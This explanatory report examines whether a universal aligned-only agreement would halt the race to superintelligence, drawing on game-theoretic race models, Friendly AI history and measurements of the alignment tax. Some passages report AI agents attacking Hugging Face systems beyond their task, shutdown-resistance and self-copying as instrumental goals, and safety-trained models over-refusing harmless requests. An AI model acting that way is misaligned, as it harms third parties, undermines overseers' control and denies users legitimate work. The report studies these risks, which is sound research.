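# Would a universal agreement to build only aligned AI halt the race to superintelligence?

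## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task. Nobody has built it yet, but some of the people who make today's systems think it may be close. One of them is Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he expects that on the current path, the next few years will bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and AI systems will increasingly drive their own development.

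American officials now use "superintelligence" for AI of every kind. The White House said in September 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Some news reports, such as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, now use the abbreviation. An ordinary chatbot counts as "SI" in that usage, but here "superintelligence" has its older sense, which does not include ordinary chatbots.

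An aligned system is an AI that reliably pursues what the people it answers to intend or value. High intelligence alone does not make a system aligned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe. Omohundro (2008) explained why the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it sounded harmless. A goal-driven system can achieve nothing while switched off and can achieve more with more resources, so it will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other computers and gather resources unless its designers take special care.

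In a race, each party hurries because it fears what happens if another finishes first. Pachocki's essay says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, because the company sees no other way to remain at the frontier. But he says he is not recommending that researchers collectively accelerate this work greatly, least of all in the short term. The two views are consistent, since a developer that slows down alone may only change who arrives first. Governments reason in a similar way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

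Suppose every government and every developer promised to build superintelligence only if it was aligned with human interests. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The nearest plan is a British proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which aims for a summit of the G20 countries in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The United States and China have announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

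### Friendly AI and the hope of 2001

The idea that a safe design might settle the matter is a quarter of a century old. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a mailing-list message of 18 April 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced the first draft of a long paper on how to make a benevolent AI. A short introduction from the same spring, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The finished paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was published on 15 June by the Singularity Institute, later known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It added the requirement that the design keep working however intelligent the AI became, so the design could not depend on the AI being limited or believing something false.

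He expected such a machine to be more than harmless. Unlike nuclear technology or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), an AI could have a conscience. A Friendly AI would willingly work on defences and refuse to develop weapons. Success with AI would therefore reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so he thought Friendly AI should come first.

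Yudkowsky also thought that making an AI friendly would take little extra work. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A rival that left friendliness out would gain so little speed that differences in funding and talent would matter more. If that is right, a treaty is hardly necessary, because developers give up almost nothing by choosing the safe design. Yudkowsky advised against regulation, and proposed supporting Friendly projects and persuading the others instead.

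His optimistic prediction assumed that computing power was sufficient for AI but not superabundant. If it were superabundant, developers could replace careful design with brute-force methods such as directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants and keeps the best performers. Most of the programmers' effort would then go into making the AI friendly, and a project that skimped on that work would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive with ten leading projects competing, but not with a hundred.

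That exception looks closer to present conditions than the main case. Pachocki says developers grow modern AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. Computation has therefore taken over much of the work that Yudkowsky assigned to programmers, although this is not directed evolution and the comparison is only a loose one. Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra work needed to make AI friendly was for a kind of hand-built AI that nobody went on to build.

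Even if making AI friendly took little extra effort, another difficulty would remain. If many projects each produce a superintelligence, nearly all of them may be good, but Yudkowsky compared the outcome to turning over a deck of cards, where sooner or later the ace of spades appears. The ace is an aggressor that overruns everyone who lacks perfect defences. His likely remedy was a single Friendly AI acting as a kind of operating system for the whole solar system, with the power to stop any person or machine from attacking another. He saw no good reason why that AI should not go at full speed to superintelligence, provided that power corrupts humans in particular and not minds in general. Any deliberate slowdown had to be short enough to give careless projects no advantage. The hope in 2001 was therefore that a safe project would end the race by winning it, rather than that rivals would agree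 to stop.

### Three things that "halting the race" can mean

An agreement among rivals is a different proposal, and whether it would "halt the race" depends on what the phrase means. It can mean that developers stop neglecting safety, stop competing to be first, or stop building superintelligence.

A small example shows how the three differ. Two developers are each ten months away from superintelligence. Proper safety work would take three more months, but each skips it for fear of the other. They then sign an agreement to do the work, and both expect to finish in thirteen months. The agreement ends the neglect of safety, but each developer still fears that the other will finish first, so each keeps buying chips, hiring away the other's staff and working through the night on everything the agreement leaves open. Superintelligence arrives in month thirteen. The November 2026 understanding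 between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI has the same structure, because according to TechRadar it leaves both countries free to seek a technological advantage.

Competition can also end while construction continues. If the two developers merged, they would have no one to beat but would still build the machine. A ban on superintelligence that everyone obeyed would stop the construction and therefore the contest to finish first, though rivals could still compete in whatever the ban allowed.

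### A rule about the kind of system, or about its power

An agreement to build only aligned AI restricts what kind of superintelligence anyone may build, but not how powerful it may be. A capability limit caps how capable an AI may be, or how much computing may go into it, whether or not it is aligned. Miotti (2026) calls for a rule of this sort in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and so does the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence in a post that VOA reported. Pachocki's proposal is closer to an aligned-only agreement. He wants widely mandated "safety bars" that developers must clear before they continue, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. The speed of development would depend on confidence in safety, with no fixed ceiling on capability.

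An aligned-only agreement is attractive because signatories would give up only the dangerous versions of AI and keep the prospect of new medicines and material abundance. Yudkowsky thought the alternative, renouncing AI altogether, was hopeless. He wrote that a decision by "us" to renounce AI presupposed a unity that humanity did not have, and that anyone who could achieve that unity could more easily end world hunger.

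For now, an aligned-only agreement and a capability limit would forbid much the same thing. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will suffice for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Under those conditions, a government that took an aligned-only promise seriously would have to refuse permission to everyone. Once a developer announced that it had an aligned design, however, an aligned-only agreement would let construction begin, while a capability limit would still forbid it. Every developer would therefore have a reason to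 be the first to make that announcement, perhaps on thin evidence.

### Aligned with whose wishes?

"Aligned" can mean more than one thing. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes following instructions in the right order of authority and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment concerns whether the AI can hold a set of high-level principles and act reasonably on them when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or when it meets unfamiliar or hostile situations. He wants such a system to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity, whether or not it believes anyone is watching. He admits that the boundary between the two is blurry, because an AI that truly cares about a person's goal has to work out the intentions and values behind it. When he speaks of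 the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment.

This is also harder to produce, because the values have to carry over to situations that training never covered. Pachocki gives the example of OpenAI's own agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

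This distinction matters a great deal for an agreement among rivals. Suppose two hostile states each own a superintelligence with perfect goal alignment, meaning that it does exactly what its government wants. Both states have kept a promise to build only aligned systems, if the promise required only goal alignment. But if one government ordered its machine to disable the other's defences, the machine would comply. A value-aligned machine might refuse. Yudkowsky described this kind of machine in 2001. His Friendly AI would accept a request from its programmers only if it would accept the same request from any other human. That independence could reassure a rival, but it may also be the feature a defence ministry is least willing to fund. The phrase "human interests" therefore does not settle the term that negotiators would fight over most.

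### What would have to be true

Whichever kind of alignment the parties chose, the agreement could succeed in full only under five conditions.

- Aligned designs exist, and developers can afford them. Researchers call the extra cost, lost performance or delay of an aligned system the alignment tax. Yudkowsky's ten-to-one estimate was, in effect, a forecast that this tax would be low.
- The parties can check that others comply, which arms-control specialists call verification. Yudkowsky doubted that any law on friendliness could be both verifiable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code: those who do not understand the idea will write code that only looks well organised.
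- The motive to race goes away. It may not, if an aligned superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to impose its will on everyone else.
- Nobody with the means to build superintelligence refuses on principle. Successionists, who hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, have little reason to sign, and the researcher Hugo de Garis foresaw a whole political camp, the "Cosmists", who would build such machines even at humanity's expense.
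- Nobody cheats unseen. A covert project might belong to a state, a company or a smaller group, and Yudkowsky expected the falling price of computing to bring AI within reach of each in turn, down to a lone hacker in a basement.

These conditions affect different outcomes. Affordable designs and reliable inspection could stop the signatories from neglecting safety even if they kept competing. The competition itself would end only if they also lost their motive to compete. The harm a refuser or a cheat could do depends on whether the aligned systems already in existence could contain a hostile one. Pachocki hopes they could, and he regards the need for such defences as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. A signatory that accepted this argument would have a reason to hurry even if it trusted every other signatory.

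## Why does a race lead developers to neglect safety, and what would an agreement change?

A developer that wants a safe AI may still skip precautions for fear of a rival, and governments made similar trade-offs long before AI. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded NATO countries, so that a breakdown in communications could not delay them. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites the decision as a case of a state accepting more danger for everyone in return for a better chance of winning.

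In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a small mathematical model of this tradeoff in a race to build the first transformative AI. Researchers who model AI races still build on it or dispute it.

### How the model works

Several teams race to build AI first. Each team has a capability, c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends when its AI is built.

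A team that wins with a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the leader's choice of safety s determines whether the trailing team tries to overtake. To do so, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. Staying behind gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore better for it whenever s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than D/e. The leader would be overtaken if it chose a safety level above D/e, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

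With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose complete safety instead, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth about 0.8 to it, against 0.5 for losing. The leader would then cut its own precautions slightly to get back in front, the trailing team would cut again, and so on. This process, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet, stops when the leader is at 0.4 and the trailing team at 0.2, because at that point the trailing team expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. Both teams would have done better if both had taken every precaution, with the leader expecting 1 instead of 0.4 and the trailing team 0.5 instead of 0.2.

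Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

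More teams usually mean more danger, unless each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions almost to nothing, as the formula D/e implies for a very small D. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

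### What a promise would change in the model

Armstrong and colleagues did not model a treaty, so applying their payoffs to an aligned-only agreement goes beyond their paper. Such an agreement would in effect require every team to choose s = 1. If both teams obey it, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero, and the more capable team wins.

Under the agreement, developers would still compete over capability, as in the earlier example of two developers, and in the model the prize for winning grows. When both teams would build equally safe AIs, finishing first instead of second is worth s × e. At the leader's safety level in the unregulated race, that is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Under the agreement it is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, because the winner gets a machine that works. The model holds capability fixed, but real developers can increase theirs, and the agreement would give them more reason to do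 so. Whether an aligned superintelligence would really be such a prize is a separate question.

Only the trailing team has a reason to cheat. When both teams take every precaution, the leader wins anyway, so it gains nothing by cutting corners, but the trailing team can raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.8. The agreement therefore needs to constrain the trailing team most, and the leader, which has the most to gain from compliance, could offer it something in return. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to reduce enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, D/e would equal 1 and both teams would choose complete safety without enforcement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain of this type, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

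Precautions that sacrificed less capability would also work. If complete safety reduced a team's capability by 0.4 units instead of a full unit, the trailing team would again have no reason to take fewer precautions than the leader. In the model, this corresponds to Yudkowsky's low alignment tax.

These calculations change if the trailing team values an unsafe AI of its own as highly as a safe one. Precautions then only slow it down, so it chooses s = 0. To stay in front, the leader has to come down to s = D = 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. The leader accepts this risk because disaster is certain if the other team wins. The trailing team thus makes disaster more likely even though it never finishes first. An ordinary but extremely hostile rival, with an enmity of 1, would force the leader down to the same level.

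The outcome is worse if the leader has signed the agreement and the reckless team has not, because a leader that keeps its word at s = 1 loses the race and disaster is certain. Breaking its word would leave a 20% chance of a good outcome. Signatories with a lead this small would therefore need a way to stop outsiders or a clause that releases them from the agreement when an outsider comes close.

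### When is a promise enough?

In game theory terms, a promise not to race needs enforcement if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but only trust if it is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each party prefers restraint if it is sure the other will also hold back, and otherwise prefers to race. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but not if the other has gone after hares.

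*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that it can produce either game. Two states each choose between "racing", which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins, and "pausing" at full safety. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues use the model to support a moratorium, but in their equations two pausing states still compete, and one still ends up with a safe superintelligence. Their "pause" is therefore closer to an aligned-only agreement than to a moratorium.

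The crucial quantity is C, the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and racing against a careful rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The formulas then give one of the states these expected payoffs:

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
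| It races, the other is careful | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| It is careful, the other races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

The column for C = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that is certain the other is complying gets 0.57 by cheating and 0.50 by complying. The agreement has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that is larger than the 0.07 gain from cheating and that states expect to face if they cheat.

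At C = 5, the states are in a stag hunt. A state that is sure the other will be careful would lose most of its payoff by cheating, so the agreement only has to provide assurance. That assurance need not be very strong. By the same formulas, a state should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the other will be. At C = 2, also a stag hunt, it needs to be about 79% sure. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a C of about 1.6, and above about 8.9 a state is better off being careful whatever the other does. If the loser of the race still keeps 30% of the prize, the stag hunt begins at a C of about 0.8.

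So much depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be and how much they think they would lose by coming second. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has risen since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but we cannot tell from it whether any government's private estimate of C is nearer to 1 or to 5.

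Company leaders' public statements also don't establish whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). A player in a stag hunt would give that answer, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely give it too, because he also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether a company would keep its pause if it could secretly resume while all the others stayed paused.

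Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe does not restrain anyone once a race is under way. The paper models two players who each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. A player that waits will either live under the other's domination or suffer the disaster that the other's AI causes. Since a disaster would hit both players whoever caused it, the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, and so does not affect the choice. A larger possible disaster therefore makes the expected result of the rush to deploy worse without changing the rush itself. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which enough harm from misalignment does turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation is stable. Tan says their players choose before the race begins, while the players in his own model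 take the rival's acceleration as given.

The harm from disaster cancels out only if a player's restraint does nothing to make disaster less likely. Under an agreement in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, a player that waits does lower the risk, so the harm no longer cancels out. Tan's result is therefore a reason to reach an agreement early, before each side sees the other's deployment as inevitable. He argues that inspection alone would slow the race during development but cause instability at the final "breakout" stage, unless the winner had to share the prize.

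### Why better safety techniques can increase the danger

According to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, progress in alignment research can make an agreement harder to keep. If a new technique cuts the risk posed by racing from 15% to 5%, the value of C at which restraint becomes stable rises from about 1.6 to about 2.9. Two states with C = 2 that had trusted each other to be careful would now both race. The technique would therefore raise the chance of catastrophe between them from zero to 5%.

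A preliminary draft by Stafford and colleagues studies this effect, known as risk compensation, in much more detail. In their model, two states compete to master a dangerous military technology, and their knowledge of it grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both sides.

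In one of their numerical examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, one stable outcome is that neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Once the risk falls below about 17%, the only stable outcome is for both states to deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Research that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements do help, because the states are already deploying everything they have and will not become more reckless.

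Bitter rivals may already be willing to deploy a risky technology, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total danger. Safety improvements are most troublesome between moderate rivals, who would have held back from something obviously dangerous but may deploy a safer version. The United States and China might be rivals of this kind over superintelligence, if both think an unaligned one would kill or disempower everybody.

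An aligned-only agreement could prevent or encourage risk compensation, depending on its standard of proof. If the parties required s to be very close to 1, a half-successful technique would change nothing, because it wouldn't be enough to justify deployment. If they accepted "aligned enough", the same technique would permit projects that developers had previously been afraid to pursue. Suppose nobody would build a system with a 50% risk of disaster, but the parties approve one with a 10% risk. The world would then be in more danger than before, even though the approved system is much safer, because someone would build it.

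Stafford and colleagues also found that a laggard is dangerous when it is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win any other way. A laggard that is further behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful and still have a chance of winning. When enmity is high, a race with a dangerous laggard can be riskier than an even race, and the leader may also take bigger risks to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. This supports the earlier point that an agreement has to satisfy whoever is in second place.

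### One winner, one decision, known capabilities

The simple model assumes that the race has one winner, so the danger is over if a careful team finishes first. But the losing team might carry on and build an unsafe system a year later, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. Safety in the first project would then protect the world only if the first AI could contain the later ones. An aligned-only agreement would have to bind the losing teams for as long as they could build an unsafe system.

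The assumption also exaggerates the pressure to race if coming second is not so bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, as Roussel and colleagues note, question how decisive the winner's advantage would be. Their paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the usual case for racing, including the belief that another actor is racing or soon will be. A credible agreement would remove that belief, but it would do little to change a government's conviction that coming second means subjugation.

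Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In other models, the careless developer alone bears the risk. One is *To regulate or not* (2019), in which AI takes many rounds of development and unsafe developers move through them faster. Who bears the harm seems to matter fairly little. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held when a disaster mainly harmed the state that caused it, because the reward for winning was enough to make both sides reckless.

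The assumption of a single decision matters more, because real developers act month after month and can respond to what they see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In the model, there is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached, and the risk grows as that firm moves further above that level. The firms "pace" if they advance together exactly as fast as safety research allows, which is close to what an aligned-only agreement would require.

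Whether firms race or pace depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. Let a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and let safety advance at a fraction g of top speed. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. If this is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not. In between, either can happen. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it had raced (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of initial profit), so neither firm can bring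 about the better outcome alone.

Firms that can see and respond to each other's moves escape the prisoner's dilemma over much of the range. Each paces as long as the other does, and both know that if either stops pacing, a race will start. Under fairly general conditions, this threat is enough to sustain pacing whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing. Faster safety research also helps, in contrast to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, because a firm that paces has less growth to give up. At the low end of the range, however, both firms earn more by racing, since a disaster costs them only their future profits and they do not count the harm to everyone else, so they would not want to sign an agreement even if they trusted each other.

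The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the other firm can still catch up when it discovers the cheating. In this model it can, because profits change gradually and no lead is permanent. If an early breakthrough in superintelligence gave one firm a decisive lead, the other could not punish it in a later round, and the single-decision games would again describe the race better.

The last assumption is that the parties know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because a team that learns how close its rival is can respond only by cutting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms cooperate more easily when they can observe each other, because each can see whether its rival has kept to the agreement and respond. The ideal inspector for an aligned-only agreement would therefore report on compliance and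 disclose as little as possible about who is ahead.

When trust is limited, detecting compliance quickly can make firms less likely to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, and that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a delay. Both firms race until disaster if trust is very low, and almost certainly stop if it is high. At middling levels of trust, they may stop together on an agreed date. Quick detection can undermine that plan because each firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, and so prefers to wait. A firm does better by stopping first only if detection is faster still, because it can then be confident that a sensible rival will soon notice and follow.

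Companies already keep some of their progress from each other, since their internal models can be well ahead of released ones. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. For intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing themselves only if the lag is short enough. If it is longer, a firm can gain enough of a lead before its rival notices to make breaking away worthwhile, even though a race follows.

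## If aligned designs were available, would developers adopt them?

Anything that slows a developer down or weakens its product puts it at a disadvantage in a race, so adoption depends first on the size of the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides this tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. Lost performance is whatever the aligned model does worse than an unaligned version of it. Development cost covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give the model feedback. Delay is the calendar time needed to turn a raw trained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

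Rivals can share much of the development cost, because once one company publishes a method, the others don't have to invent it. Lost performance recurs every time somebody uses the model, and can be measured by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, it costs 100% more to run. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it costs 30% more. How much a delay hurts a company depends on the competition. A monopolist that launches six weeks late loses six weeks of sales, but a company with a close rival may lose its lead.

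Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between ways to pay the alignment tax and ways to reduce it, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. An aligned-only agreement is a way to pay it, because every developer would have to bear it at once and none would fall behind the others by doing so.

### Why a developer might pay without an agreement

Customers have little use for a system that ignores instructions. Developers also make models obedient and useful largely through the same process. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes this stage as teaching a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company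 that skipped this stage to save on alignment would lose much of what makes a model useful, so it would have little to sell.

Lawsuits give developers another reason to adopt aligned designs. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks on Hugging Face, as Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The people who run these companies also have a personal reason, because they would be among the victims of an AI that escaped human control.

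Anthropic's founders bet on motives like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for whichever company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards good practice. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices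 because they want the job.

Customers, however, reward only what they notice. Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that did this while working for a customer might still deliver excellent work to that customer and harm someone else. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but agree that it cannot ensure safety by itself. In Tan's model of a race already under way, fear of disaster does not hold anyone back either. These motives should therefore lead developers to adopt alignment that makes a product pleasant and dependable, but they are less likely to make them pay for protection against rare, hidden or catastrophic failures.

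### Measurements of the tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment tax on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training used flat refusals after a short, fixed thought. Another used examples from the SafeChain dataset, in which a model reasons at length before refusing. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

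| Version of the model | Correct answers in maths and science | Harmful questions it answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With added training on flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With added training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they roughly halved the model's accuracy and left it worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. The reasoned refusals reduced accuracy less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. Either kind of training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight specialised chips, so it required very little effort from developers, but the loss of performance was very large. With another model, LIMO32B, the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4% and did not make its answers any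 safer.

This crude method probably exaggerates what a careful company would lose. The training consisted only of refusals, so nothing in it maintained the model's mathematical ability. The test also defined harm broadly. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for a Spanish swear word. Refusing such questions is a small part of reliably pursuing people's intentions.

Later methods have reduced the loss. One, listed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest for safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers earlier attempts and concludes that they reduced the loss but still left general ability slightly lower.

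A Chinese team, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), claims in *SAVeR²* to have effectively eliminated it. Training alters a model in many small steps. At each step, their method calculates one change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning, then checks whether the two conflict. If the safety change would move the model one unit towards safety but half a unit backwards in reasoning, the method cancels the backward half-unit and keeps the rest. When the two changes point in nearly opposite directions, little of the safety change remains, so the team favours reasoning examples that conflict with it least. They prove that, to a first approximation, no step harms reasoning. Smaller losses can still add up over many steps, but the proof sets an upper limit on them.

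In a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8. The average of its eight safety scores rose from 60.8 to 94.3 (the paper prints 65.8 instead of 60.8, which does not match the scores it lists). In a model with 671 billion parameters, the score for keeping its reasoning free of harmful content rose from 38 to 73, while its knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That run used 1,024 chips, so the development cost was no longer trivial.

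Some of the tax seems to have shifted to refusals of harmless requests, which ability tests don't measure. One of the models that Sun and colleagues started from refused 4.7% of harmless requests. After safety training, it refused 22.3% when the training included examples meant to prevent this, and 47.7% when it didn't. These refusals make the model less useful to customers, whatever its score in mathematics.

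OpenAI has studied what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. A second AI, the monitor, can read that reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, which works much better than watching only the model's actions and answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 tests of how well this works in *Monitoring Monitorability*. For most of them, the score is the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that caught 90% and cleared 95% would score 0.855, and one that guessed at random would score 0.25.

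OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models of several sizes, the largest with about 100 times the computing of the smallest, and varies how long each one reasons. A small model that reasons for a long time can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. However, it needs more computing for every answer and is slightly less capable. The paper calls this a "monitorability tax" and says that developers may need to accept it to deploy more capable models safely. The extra computing grows with the number of customers. The comparison is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested ability only in mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra time that users would wait.

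Companies cannot expect models' reasoning to become readable just because the models become more capable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a weak and inconsistent relationship between how capable a model is and how easy it is to monitor. Training one small model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

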